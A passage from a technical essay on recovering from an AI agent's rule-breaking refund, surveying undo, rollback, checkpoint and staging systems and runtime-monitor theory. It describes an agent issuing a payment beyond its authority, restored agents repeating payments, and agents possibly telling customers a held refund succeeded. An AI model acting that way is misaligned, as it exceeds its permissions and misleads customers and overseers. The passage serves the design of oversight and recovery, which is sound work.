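Retro needs someone to identify the original bad action. Its successor, Warp, can start from a corrected program instead, as Chandra, Kim and colleagues describe in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*. The administrator applies a security fix retroactively, and Warp reruns past requests that might have used the faulty code. The flaw made no difference to a request that gives the same result as before, but a request whose result changes may have been an attack, so Warp repairs whatever depended on it. Chandra and colleagues used Warp to recover a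 wiki from six different attacks.

The shop could do something similar if it found that its refund tool had not been enforcing another rule, such as a ban on refunds for gift cards. It could rerun the day's refund requests through the corrected tool in a test environment and look for any that it rejects. This would reveal bad refunds even if no monitor had flagged them.

But replay can produce differences that have nothing to do with the fault. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, removing an attacker's account freed its user number. When Retro recreated Alice's account, she would have received the attacker's number instead of her own, and Retro would have had to repeat her whole session. Kim and colleagues fixed this by making the repair try her original number first. Warp similarly records the results of functions that can give different answers each time, and reuses them.

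Language models make this problem worse because the same request can produce different text or tool calls. The shop can reuse a recorded response if the model's input has not changed. Once the repair changes the input, the old response may no longer fit, and a new one may differ for reasons unrelated to the refund. Replaying ordinary programs, such as the check on the daily total, is probably safer than rerunning the agent and treating its new actions as what should have happened.

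Warp also can't replay an action that no longer makes sense. If a user edited a wiki page that the attacker had created, the repair removes the page, so there is nothing to apply the edit to. Warp queues the conflict and prompts the user about it at the next login.

### Repair across several companies

The refund on order 17 involves the payment company, the mail provider and the shop's own software. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, which extends selective undo to services that belong to different organizations. Each service keeps its own history and gives every request an identifier. During a repair, one service can message another to delete or replace a past request, or to add a missing one. It can also correct a response it sent earlier.

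In the main test of Aire, an administrator switched on a faulty setting in a login service. An attacker used it to impersonate a user on a question-and-answer site and posted some code, which the site copied to a third service. The administrator then used Aire to delete the request that had changed the setting. The login service sent a corrected response to the question site, and the site removed the attacker's post and sent the third service a request to delete its copy. The question site reran 105 of its 2,196 requests, which took less than half as long as the original workload.

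The third service may be offline, so Aire doesn't wait for it. The other two repair themselves immediately and keep a message for the third. This closes the security hole sooner, but for a while some services show the corrected history and others still show the old one, and their programs have to handle the mismatch.

The ability to change past actions can also be misused. Aire lets each service decide who may request a repair, and a service can refuse a request that has expired credentials. An agent with unrestricted authority to order repairs could delete legitimate refunds as well as mistaken ones, so the shop should limit that authority.

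Aire works only where the other organization runs it too. If the payment company doesn't, the shop has to use an ordinary charge or reversal. The question site had also emailed its users a daily summary that included the attacker's post. Aire could only send the site's administrator a corrected version, and someone would still have to tell the readers. Aire also can't undo the disclosure of private data, though Chandra and colleagues suggest it could identify data that someone could read only because of the attack.

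### What an agent's log has to contain

Dependencies are harder to establish inside an agent than between ordinary programs because the model reads everything that has happened so far before each call. Any earlier step might have influenced that call. *CausalFlow* treats every step as depending on all the steps before it. If the shop did the same, it would have to count the address update as a consequence of the refund just because the update came later.

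*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) offers a way to narrow this down for agents that have stored a false note. The method builds a graph from the note to the claims, plans and tool calls that may have relied on it. It then exempts any step that a trusted source independently supports, and repeats only the affected work that bears on the answer. The address update would be exempt because the customer had given her new address herself. The method repairs the agent's trace and memory, but effects in other systems need a compensating action or an interface that can reset them.

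A false note can also survive in other forms. If the agent turned its note about $300 refunds into a summary and a saved refund procedure, deleting the note would leave both in use. *MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws everything derived from a bad source before rebuilding it, so the agent cannot use an old version in the meantime. In the paper's tests, systems without this kind of repair exposed agents to invalid memories at rates of 69.8% to 94.3%. MemoRepair reduced this to zero, provided it had a complete record of which items were derived from which.

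Few systems record what an action relied on and what it changed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, finds that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that reversing outside effects is rarer still. The survey attributes this gap to what happens when the agent acts. If the software does not make the record then, a later repair has no reliable list of consequences to work through.

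In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge relies on such details to decide whether an agent did its duty. They built pairs of runs, one that complied with a duty and one that violated it. When they removed the record of which action had relied on which information, the two runs looked identical to the judge in 65 of 79 pairs. Restoring the record made 63 of those 65 pairs distinguishable again. The study tested judgments about violations, not repairs, but repairs need the same evidence. If the shop's log doesn't show that the program read the day's total before it turned the customer away at 10:30, nobody can use the log to connect that refusal to order 17.

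## Restoring a checkpoint, and what restoring leaves in place

A rollback returns stored state to an earlier saved version, or checkpoint. The shop can replace its ledger with the copy from 09:59, before the agent touched order 17, without knowing what the agent changed. Compensating for a wrong entry requires knowing which entry was wrong. Rollback is therefore usually the better remedy for many interrelated file changes on a machine that only the agent uses. It works much less well for order 17, because the money has gone to a customer and other people have been using the same database.

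### What a checkpoint has to contain

An agent's state includes its conversation with the model, the files it has changed and the programs it has started. DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), a tool for saving terminal sessions, adds smaller items such as background jobs and session settings.

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a checkpoint omits some of this state. For each of three agents, they took 100 tasks the agent had solved and replayed the recorded runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent's commands. They crashed each run once at a random point and restored different parts of the state. The table gives the share of runs that still ended correctly.

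| What they restored | Claude Code, terminal tasks | iFlow, terminal tasks | SWE-agent, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and running programs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Code repair depends almost entirely on the final files, but the terminal tasks often needed a program running in the background. Restoring files while a program is still running causes a different problem. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that the program's memory then holds the contents of files that no longer exist on the disk.

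A replayed agent cannot notice that something is missing and fix it, so Wu and colleagues also ran 50 terminal tasks with a live model. The live agents solved 28% of the tasks when only the conversation was restored, compared with 6% in replay. They solved 34% when the files were restored too, compared with 48% in replay. The agents' attempts to repair the environment sometimes seem to have made it worse.

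If a rollback leaves the conversation unchanged, the conversation still describes changes that have been undone. But restoring it too removes the agent's record of its mistake, which the agent may then repeat. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the conversation along with the files, then inserts a summary of the failed attempt that the agent wrote before the rollback. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the conversation unchanged and adds a note describing the restored state and the results of earlier attempts.

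Zhuang and colleagues tested their method on 82 engineering tasks. With both models, agents that could rewind finished more tasks than agents that continued from the damaged state or started again with notes. But the summary is meant to help the agent find a better route to its goal, and it mentions a payment that has already gone out only if the agent includes it.

### How copying only the changes makes checkpoints cheap

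When a violation is detected late, a checkpoint helps only if the operator took it before the violation, which in practice means taking checkpoints often. Copying everything each time would be slow, but Dong and colleagues found that an agent changed on average only about 0.005% of its files by size and 12.2% of its programs' memory between steps. In a sandbox with 10 GB of files, that is about half a megabyte of file changes per step.

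With copy-on-write, the system makes the existing files read-only at a checkpoint and places an empty layer on top. When the agent edits a file, the system copies the affected block into the new layer and changes the copy. Reads check the newest layer first. To restore the checkpoint, the system discards the new layer, and the old files are still underneath. Memory works similarly. DeltaBox keeps a frozen copy of the running program, and a restored program shares the frozen copy's memory until it writes to that memory.

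On code-repair tasks, DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, all of it while the agent was waiting for the model to reply. It took 1.86 milliseconds on average to restore one, or 9.29 if it had discarded the frozen copy and had to load the saved state. E2B, a commercial sandbox that the researchers ran on their own machines, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore.

Crab monitors the operating system for lasting changes and skips the checkpoint when a step makes none. It found no lasting change in 70% to 87% of steps, depending on the agent. A tool's name is not enough to identify these steps, because a command that runs a script looks the same whether the script prints a line or deletes a folder. With one crash per task, runs under Crab took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crashes and no checkpoints. Saving the full state after every step made runs take up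 to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a machine.

Some agents could also use a rollback to undo their own mistakes. In one of Wu and colleagues' recorded runs, an agent spent about three minutes trying to stop a program that would not exit. They estimate from the recording, without rerunning the agent, that a rollback command would have cut the whole run from 434 seconds to 307.

### What Claude Code's rewind covers

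The rewind feature in Claude Code, a coding agent, is narrower than these research systems. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code makes a checkpoint before each user prompt and keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints. The user can restore the conversation, the files or both. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's copies about 30 days after it last saved one.

The feature tracks changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools, and it has several gaps:

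- It does not track changes made by shell commands, so it may be unable to bring back a file that the agent deleted that way.
- It does not restore most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts.
- It normally misses edits that the user or another session makes, unless they affect a file that the current session has also edited.
- It skips files that are links to other files.

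According to Anthropic's developer page on file checkpointing, a rewind can reverse a shell command's change to a file if an editing tool had already modified that file. The limited coverage of shell changes could matter a good deal, since shell commands made up 60.4% of the tool calls in Wu and colleagues' terminal recordings, although many of those commands changed nothing. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history.

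AgentRewind closes some of these gaps by recording every change in the agent's working folder, whichever tool made it, but it does not cover anything outside that folder. Zhuang and colleagues state that it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. *L3M* (2026), which describes another agent system with a rewind, reports the same limit for anything that has already left the machine.

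### The output commit problem

This limit is much older than language-model agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* defines the "outside world", a term from fault-tolerance research, as all the input and output devices that cannot roll back to an earlier state. A printer is a simple case, because restoring the computer does not take the ink off the page. The output commit problem is deciding when a program can safely send something to the outside world, given that it may later have to recover from an earlier state.

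The usual solution is to save enough information before sending each message. If the program crashes after printing a cheque, it can then recover to a state in which it knows it printed the cheque. Each message has to wait until the save is complete, but the program never has to recover to a point before it sent the message.

This does not solve the shop's problem. A careful save at 10:00 ensures that the software still has a record of the refund after a crash at 10:03. At 11:00, however, the shop wants to return to a time before the refund, and saving the software's state does not reverse the refund at the payment company. The shop could return to 09:59 without leaving anything behind only if it had not yet sent the refund or the email.

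### Restoring order 17 to 09:59

Suppose that when the verdict arrives, the shop restores its whole database and the agent's conversation to 09:59. This erases the customer's new address and the record of a $50 refund that a clerk made to someone else at 10:20.

| What happened after 09:59 | After the restore |
|---|---|
| Agent refunded $240 | The customer still has the money |
| Agent wrote the refund into the ledger | The entry is gone |
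| Agent emailed the customer | The customer still has the email |
| Agent updated the address | The old address is back |
| Agent closed the ticket | The ticket is open |
| Clerk refunded another customer $50 | The money is paid, but the entry is gone |

The ledger is now less accurate than it was before the restore. If the day's refunds stood at $1,000 at 09:59, the ledger shows $1,000 again, but the payment company has paid out $1,290. Charging the $240 back would still leave the clerk's $50 missing from the ledger. If the restore also erased a supervisor's approval for another refund, the monitor might later find no approval and report a violation, even though that refund had complied with rule A.

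The shop could restore the 09:59 copy to a separate machine and take only the old ledger and ticket records from it. Someone would then have to decide which records to take, so the rollback would lose its main advantage over compensation.

In Planarian, Guo and colleagues restore local files and programs from a checkpoint, but they undo changes to an outside database one at a time instead of restoring the whole database. Before each change, the software copies the old values of the affected rows, and it refuses any request it has no way to reverse. On a rollback, it undoes the agent's changes starting with the most recent. This would leave the clerk's ledger entry alone. But if the ledger also kept the day's total in a single row, restoring the old value of $1,000 would erase the clerk's $50 from the total.

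Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent can read or write, an assumption that few shared business databases would meet. In their test on 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3% to the completion time, but the test did not include other users.

### Rewind, repair and replay

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) presents an older system, built for a mail server, that restores everything and then puts the legitimate work back. An operator might discover after several hours that a misconfigured filter had been losing messages. Restoring a backup would fix the server but lose all the mail that had arrived since the backup was made.

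Their software sits between the users and the server and records each request before the server handles it. It records what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, and does not rely on what the server did with the request. Recovery then has three steps:

1. Rewind: the operator restores the whole server, including its operating system, to a time before the fault.
2. Repair: the operator fixes the cause, for example by correcting the filter.
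3. Replay: the software sends the recorded requests to the repaired server, which handles them again.

Brown and Patterson restore the whole server because they may not know what the fault has damaged, and a more selective undo could miss something. They replay requests rather than old disk contents, which would overwrite the repair. Retro, a later intrusion-recovery system, restores only what the attack affected.

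A replay can contradict what people have already seen, for example when the corrected filter removes a message that a user has read. The software records what each user saw, compares it with the replayed result, and puts a message in the user's mailbox apologising for and explaining any difference. It ignores changes to anything nobody had looked at, since most of those are the improvements the operator wanted. If a user deleted a message after reading it and the replay changes its text, the software cancels the deletion and tells the user, who may have wanted to keep the corrected version.

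A faulty mail server may reject a message that it should have accepted, and the sender may react by phoning instead. The software therefore notifies the sender immediately that delivery has failed but that it will keep trying, typically for four hours, before it sends a final rejection. If the operator repairs the server within that time, the replay delivers the message. After the final rejection, the software never delivers it, because the sender may already have acted on the failure.

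With 10,000 simulated users, the rewind took 590 seconds, mostly because the storage system could not go back and then forward again without copying files. The storage system's built-in restore took 8 seconds but cannot be undone. The replay handled 8.8 requests per second, against a peak of 6.7 in normal use, so an hour of peak traffic would take about 46 minutes to replay. Brown and Patterson had not yet tested whether the system helped human operators.

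For order 17, the shop could rewind to 09:59, change the refund tool so that it waits for approval on refunds above $200, and replay the morning's requests. The replay would restore the new address and the clerk's ledger entry. But the shop's software sends money, while Brown and Patterson's server mostly receives messages. The replay would therefore have to reuse the payment company's recorded responses, or the clerk's customer would get another $50.

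The repaired records would then list the agent's refund as awaiting approval, although the customer already had the $240. The replay could reveal this mismatch, but the shop would still have to charge her card and explain why. Brown and Patterson likewise do not try to unsend email.

### When a restored agent repeats a payment

Restoring the agent's conversation to 09:59 creates a further risk. The agent may well pay the customer again, because the ticket is open, she is asking for a refund, and nothing in the conversation shows that the agent has already paid her.

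The payment company's check for repeated reference numbers fails if the agent chose the number after 09:59, because the restore has erased it and the agent will choose another. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such checks assume a retried request will be identical to the original. An ordinary program can usually repeat a request exactly, but a language model writes it again from scratch. The result can differ even with the model's randomness set to zero, because of small rounding differences in the hardware.

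Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked for repeated reference numbers. When they restored the agent to a checkpoint just before a transfer, it made a duplicate transfer in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 0 of 10 without a restore. The restore caused the duplicates, but ten trials with one model don't establish how common they are in practice. A true rate of about 70% could also produce ten out of ten, and an earlier checkpoint might give different results.

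Their survey of 12 agent frameworks suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. All 12 had reports of trouble with side effects, including repeated emails and charges, and none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The survey only counts reports, and some of the repeats had causes other than a restore.

Older recovery systems avoid repeating actions by logging every unpredictable event, so that a restarted program can follow exactly the same path. Crab logs the model's replies for the same purpose. Suppose an agent writes "a" to a file and then adds "b", and recovery after a crash restores the finished file but an earlier state of the agent. If the agent added "b" again, the file would read "abb". When the agent repeats a request to the model, Crab returns the stored reply and skips the finished actions, until the agent has caught up with the file.

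Restoring a checkpoint and reusing the agent's old replies suits a crash, after which the operator wants the same run to continue. If a shop's agent has issued a refund that broke the rules, the shop wants it to do something different, and reusing the old replies would lead it to issue the same refund again. The agent needs a record of what has already happened in outside systems, kept where the restore cannot erase it.

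ACRFence is a design for such a record. It logs each irreversible call, with its arguments and the response, at the point where calls leave the agent. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. The model ignores details that normally vary, such as reference numbers, and checks those that show intent, such as the amount and recipient. If the new call matches an old one, the agent receives the old response and no money moves. If the call differs in substance, ACRFence blocks it, shows the earlier entry and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of the task.

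Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes. If it mistook a legitimate new refund for a repeat, the agent would report a payment that the customer never received. The log would also have to include compensations. Suppose the shop charges the $240 back and a supervisor then approves the refund after all. The new refund looks just like the old one, and returning the old response would leave the customer without her money. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes REMIT, a later remedy of the same kind that works inside the software that runs the agent.

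For order 17, the shop might not need a model to make the comparison. Rule B allows only one refund per order, so the shop's software could build the reference number from the order number. A restored agent would then send the same reference even if it worded the request differently, and the payment company could reject the duplicate. This works only when a simple rule defines what counts as a repeat.

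A restore can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already spent. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both trials, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same principle to permissions. An agent that starts from an old checkpoint regains only the permissions that are still valid, not those withdrawn since. If a crash leaves the outcome of an outside call unknown, Agent libOS keeps the outcome marked as unknown and does not automatically retry the call.

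## Holding actions back until the verdict is final

A restore cannot bring back the $240, because the shop sent the money an hour before anyone could know that the refund broke rule A. Staging avoids this problem by holding the refund request in a queue until the verdict on rule A is final. The agent requests the refund at 10:00 and carries on working. If a supervisor approves the refund at 10:40, the shop sends it then. If nobody has approved it by 11:00, the shop deletes the request and has no payment to reverse.

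### What a monitor gains from delay

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce in this way. They treat a monitor as a machine that reads the actions a program tries to take and outputs the actions that take effect. The simplest kind can only stop the program. Others can also drop single actions or insert new ones. An edit automaton can do all of these, so it can hold an action back and release it later.

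A monitor that holds actions back must meet two requirements. Its output must always obey the rule (soundness), and it must preserve the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule (transparency). A monitor that blocked every refund would be sound but not transparent.

The rules a monitor can enforce depend on how strictly one reads transparency. Under the strict reading, called precise enforcement, the monitor must let each action of a good run through before it processes the next. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if a program may take any actions in any order, even an edit automaton can precisely enforce only safety rules, which are rules whose violations no later event can repair. Rule B is a safety rule, but Rule A isn't, because an approval at 10:40 repairs a violation at 10:00.

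With order 17, for example, the monitor must stop the refund at 10:00 if no approval will ever come, and pass it on if one will come at 10:40. But at 10:00 it can't determine whether an approval will come.

Effective enforcement, the looser reading, only requires the output to be equivalent to the original run, and it allows the monitor to delay actions. An edit automaton can then enforce any rule that a program can check on a finished run. It holds every action until the trace so far obeys the rule, then releases all the held actions. The monitor therefore releases the whole run if it obeys the rule, and otherwise releases the longest opening part that does.

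The monitor doesn't always have to hold every action. In one of the paper's examples, a customer at a market must pay for the apples she takes, and the monitor releases both actions together. If she pays first and then browses before taking the apples, the monitor lets the browsing through. The shop can likewise let the agent's address update through while the refund waits, because neither depends on the other.

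### Events that the shop cannot hold back

In theory, a monitor can be an edit automaton, which may insert any missing action, so it could satisfy rule A by adding the supervisor's approval itself. A shop doesn't have that power. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) uses a more realistic model that ranks actions by how much control the monitor has over them. The shop can hold the agent's refund, but it can only watch for the supervisor's approval, the customer's next move and the passing of 11:00.

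An edit automaton can release an action as soon as the trace obeys the rule, but this is safe only if it can stop any later action that would break the rule. Suppose the shop adds rule C, which forbids refunding an order if the customer's bank reverses the original payment on the same day, since the customer would then get her money back twice. At 10:00 the bank has not reversed the payment, so the automaton would release the refund. If the bank reverses the payment at 15:00, which the shop cannot prevent, the refund breaks rule C.

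### The release test

A safer test is to release an effect only when no continuation of the run can turn it into a violation. Write u for the trace so far, e for the held effect, φ for the rule and σ for a continuation. The shop may release e if

ueσ obeys φ for every σ made up of events that the shop cannot hold back.

This is Bauer and colleagues' condition for a final verdict of "satisfied", applied to the trace as it would look after the release, except that σ leaves out actions the shop can still stop. Without that exception, the first refund on an order would never pass under rule B, because a second might follow. If every refund, including those by clerks, goes through the stage, the shop can release the first immediately and stop the second when it arrives.

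Elkoussy and Perez's gate releases a call unless a violation is already certain, whereas this test holds the call until compliance is certain. Under rule C, the refund would wait until midnight. Under rule A, it passes the test when a supervisor approves it. If no supervisor has approved it by 11:00, nothing that happens later can make the refund comply, and the shop can delete the request.

| Agent's step | While the refund waits | If a supervisor approves at 10:40 | If nobody approves by 11:00 |
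|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $240 | Waits in the queue | Goes out | Never goes out |
| Write the ledger | Shows the refund as pending | Shows it as paid | Shows it as cancelled |
| Email the customer | Waits in the queue | Goes out after the refund | Never goes out |
| Update the address | Takes effect at 10:03 | Stays | Stays |
| Close the ticket | Ticket stays open | Ticket closes | Ticket stays open |

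The shop has to reword rule A slightly for this to work. The original rule requires an approval in the 60 minutes after the refund. A refund released at 10:40 comes after its approval, so a monitor applying the original rule would require another approval before 11:40. The new rule should count the 60 minutes from the agent's request and accept an approval that comes before the payment.

### The cost of waiting

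If the approval comes at 10:40, the customer gets her money 40 minutes later than she would without staging. The longest wait is an hour, or 75 minutes if approval records can reach the monitor 15 minutes late.

A shop that makes 30 refunds an hour above $200, with an average wait of 40 minutes, would have about 20 requests in the queue at any moment. Some of those customers will write in again to ask where their money is. If another agent picks up the new message, it needs to see the pending refund, or it may request a second one.

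The delay affects every customer but prevents a loss on only a few refunds. Suppose supervisors would refuse one refund in 100, and the shop could never recover the $240 it had paid. Staging then saves an average of $2.40 per refund, so it is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than that in support time and lost goodwill. If the shop could usually charge the card again, the saving would be smaller. If the unrecoverable loss were $24,000 and the refusal rate stayed the same, staging would be justified even if each delay cost up to $240.

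### Rules with no deadline

If rule A had no 60-minute limit, an approval would still release the refund, but a request that no supervisor answered would stay in the queue forever. The shop would break no rule, since it had paid nothing, but the monitor would never reach the final verdict that allows the shop to delete the request and tell the customer.

Without Rule C's one-day limit, staging would block every refund, including the harmless ones. The bank could always reverse the payment the next day, so no refund would ever pass the release test. The same would happen to actions checked against the 43 formulas for which Bauer and colleagues' monitors can only output "inconclusive".

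The shop therefore needs a time limit, even an arbitrary one. It might delete any request that has waited 24 hours for an approval. This gives up some transparency, because an approval after 25 hours would have satisfied the rule, which sets no deadline, but the request no longer exists. A useful limit for the bank's reversal might be months, which is far too long to keep a customer waiting. The shop then needs a different response, such as paying now and compensating if the bank reverses the payment, refusing the refund, or asking a person.

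### How Atomix holds and releases effects

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a stage for agents' tool calls. It groups calls whose effects belong together into a transaction, which for order 17 could contain the refund, the ledger entry, the email and the closing of the ticket. Each tool has an adapter, a small piece of code that tells Atomix which resources a call reads or changes and how to treat its effect:

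- Atomix runs a reversible call, such as a database write or a refundable purchase, immediately, and compensates for it if the transaction fails.
- It stores a bufferable call, such as a write to a local file, and runs it at the commit.
- It holds an irreversible call, such as an email or a money transfer, and sends it at the commit.

The shop has to label the refund irreversible, even though it could plausibly count as reversible because the shop can charge the customer again. If it were labeled reversible, Atomix would send it at 10:00, and staging would not help with rule A.

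A transaction then goes through four stages:

1. Execution: the agent calls its tools, and the adapters record what each call reads and changes. Each transaction gets a number, called its epoch, that fixes its place in the order of work. When Atomix holds a call, it replies to the agent that the call is queued.
2. Sealing: once every call has returned, the orchestrator (the program that runs the agents) declares the transaction complete. If a further read or effect turns up later, Atomix aborts the transaction.
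3. Frontier check: Atomix waits until all earlier work on the same resources has finished.
4. Settlement: Atomix commits the transaction or aborts it.

For the third stage, every resource r has a counter called its frontier. The orchestrator raises frontier(r) to e only when every transaction that touches r and has a number below e has finished. A transaction T with number e(T) may commit when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed.

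Suppose transaction 8 is for order 17, and another agent is changing the same order in transaction 7. The order's frontier stays at 7 until transaction 7 finishes, so the refund waits until then, but work on order 18 doesn't delay it.

When the frontiers allow a commit, Atomix also checks whether anything the agent read has changed since. If so, it aborts the transaction and schedules a retry. Otherwise, it runs a pre-commit test if the developer has supplied one, and then sends the held calls in the order it recorded them. When it aborts a transaction, it deletes the held calls, compensates for the reversible calls in reverse order, and reports any residue to the operator.

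Atomix can't guarantee that two irreversible calls both take effect. It might send the refund and then fail to send the email because the mail server is down. Atomix retries the email a limited number of times, and if that fails, it stops and records which call went out. Ensuring that either both calls take effect or neither does would require the payment company and the mail provider to support a shared commit procedure, which ordinary web services and mail servers don't.

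### How Atomix performed

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery by running GPT-4.1 on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. A run counted as a clean success if it completed the task without leaving duplicates, residue or unresolved compensations. Atomix achieved this in 57% of runs, while six alternatives, including a saga, scored between 0% and 7%. Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and runs it again, scored 53%. Atomix had only one more clean success than checkpoint replay, 17 against 16, so this test gives no reason to prefer Atomix.

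The difference appeared when the task included an email that must not be sent. Mohammadi and colleagues made the transaction fail in five ways and ran 100 trials of each: a tool failed, the system chose a different plan, the data went out of date, the pre-commit test rejected the transaction, or a call timed out.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Reserve first, confirm later | 0 |
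| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No transaction | 500 |
| Atomix with the email labelled wrongly | 300 |

Each of the compared methods also delivered all 500 emails in a matching test where the email should go out, so Atomix didn't achieve zero leaks by blocking everything. With 500 trials, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. The saga did badly because it sent the email immediately and could only compensate afterwards.

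Two other methods matched Atomix, but only after the researchers wrote special code for the email tool. Those methods needed 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, while an Atomix adapter needed 17. Atomix's result depends on the adapter's label, as the last row shows. The researchers wrote their own versions of all the alternatives, so these figures don't measure commercial products.

Atomix's advantage narrows when the alternatives also have such code. In a test that combined faults, competing agents and irreversible confirmations, 65% of its runs were clean at the higher fault rate, compared with 62% or 63% for the three closest methods. Its other advantages were less waiting, fewer rejected commits or less code.

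### Adding the rule check

The frontier check tests only whether earlier conflicting work has finished. On order 17, all of that work may have finished by 10:06, and Atomix would then send the refund without approval. To prevent this, the shop has to put rule A into the pre-commit test, which Atomix provides for such checks but leaves the developer to write.

Atomix commits if that test passes and aborts if it fails, with no third outcome. At 10:06 the verdict on rule A is inconclusive, so committing would release the refund too early, and aborting would cancel a refund that the supervisor might approve at 10:40. The orchestrator therefore has to wait until the verdict is final before requesting the commit, then check the rule again just before the release. Mohammadi and colleagues note that moving a frontier forward too early is unsafe, while holding it back too long only delays work.

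An hour's delay can spread to other refunds, though. If each refund updates a shared daily total, and the adapter lists that total as a resource, every later refund has to wait for order 17 to finish, even one below $200 that needs no approval. The shop could avoid this by updating the total only after the payment, in a separate transaction. Leaving the total out of the adapter's list would be dangerous. When the researchers made the adapters' resource lists too narrow, conflicting changes got through in 66 of 200 cases.

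The queue must also survive a restart. A crash is much more likely during an hour's wait than during a fraction of a second, and losing the request would mean that an approved customer never got her money. Atomix is a single-process prototype, and the researchers checked its protection against duplicates after a crash only with small tests of the code. A shop would need stronger evidence before using it to hold payments.

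### Private copies of files and desktops

Changes to files are easier to stage, because the agent can work on a private copy and see the real results of its edits. In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) propose the branch context, which combines a private view of the files with a group of running programs. An agent fixing the shop's refund software could try three repairs at once, each in its own branch. Each branch stores only the files changed in it.

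When a repair passes its tests, its branch commits. The system applies the branch's deletions to the original folder, copies in its changed files and invalidates the other two branches, since they started from files that are now out of date. A branch can contain other branches, which commit to the branch above them. In Wang and Zheng's early tests of the file system, creating a branch took less than 350 microseconds, however large the original folder was, and a small commit took less than a millisecond. The part that would control the running programs is a proposed addition to Linux.

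This design suits tests that finish in seconds or minutes. The original folder becomes read-only while branches exist, to prevent conflicts. If a branch waited an hour for a supervisor, nobody else could edit the folder for that hour. The first branch to commit also wins automatically, so the shop would have to stop a branch from committing before the monitor's verdict was final.

*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. It copies a running desktop, including open windows and program memory, so the user can keep working in the original while the agent works in the copy. At the end, the user's desktop either adopts the agent's whole copy or merges selected files from it, with a policy or a person resolving conflicts. On tasks in which agents branched and rolled back, TClone was up to 1.9 times as fast as a system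 that copied virtual machines and up to 1.5 times as fast as one that saved and restored containers.

A copied desktop can still affect the outside world. TClone closes connections to outside services when it makes the copy, because a bank's server couldn't treat two desktops as one customer. But the copy may reconnect, and if the agent then clicks "Send refund" in the browser, it sends real money. Huang and colleagues state that TClone does not commit, merge or roll back emails and payments. They suggest restricting the copy's network access, delaying its outside actions or requiring approval for them. A copied desktop therefore also needs something like Atomix's queue.

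### Checking again just before the release

Holding a refund for approval adds a risk, because the facts can change while the request is in the queue. Suppose a clerk who doesn't know about the pending request refunds order 17 by hand at 10:30. The supervisor approves the agent's refund at 10:40, which satisfies rule A, but sending it would now break rule B.

Salas designed *Authority at Commit Time* for this problem. Agents in this design can only propose effects, and a central service decides whether to carry them out. Each proposal lists the policies and facts it relied on, along with the versions of the model, tools and rule checker that produced it. When a proposal arrives, the service does the following:

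1. It compares the list with the current state. If something relevant has changed, it rejects the proposal as stale, and the agent starts again from current information.
2. If nothing relevant has changed, it runs the current version of the rule check.
3. If the check passes, it records its decision and an instruction to send the effect in a single indivisible step.
4. A separate program then carries out the instruction, using an identifier that prevents a second copy from taking effect.

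A change elsewhere, such as a new delivery policy, doesn't invalidate the refund. If the service is unavailable, nothing goes out until it returns.

The service decides as soon as a proposal arrives, so the shop should submit the refund after the 10:40 approval, not at 10:00. The service would then find the clerk's refund and reject the agent's proposal, and the agent could recheck the order and close the ticket. Submitting later also shortens the gap between the last check and the payment from an hour to the time it takes to send the request. Once the service has accepted a proposal, a later change of policy does not cancel it.

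Salas tested a version of this with recorded proposals from a language model, running all the services on one computer. When he withdrew an AI component from eight tasks, those tasks switched to a replacement, while eight others kept the original. Each task took effect exactly once. The test shows that the mechanism can work, but the service can only compare the dependencies it knows about. If the agent's proposal didn't list the order's refund history and the rule check didn't look it up, the service would miss the clerk's refund.

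### What the agent believes while its action waits

Atomix's "queued" reply is accurate, but an agent may treat it as a success. If the customer is waiting in a live chat, the agent might tell her her money is on its way. The shop can hold an email for an hour but can hardly hold a chat reply that long. If it then deletes the refund at 11:00, it has to correct a false promise, even though it never sent the money.

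The agent could also make the opposite mistake and treat "queued" as a failure. It might offer store credit instead, which rule B doesn't cover, and the customer would receive both if the supervisor later approved the refund. A tool that returned its usual success message for a held call would be worse, because the agent would base every later step on the false belief that the call had gone through. Mohammadi and colleagues' measures of clean success and leaked emails don't show how often agents misread the reply or what they told customers.

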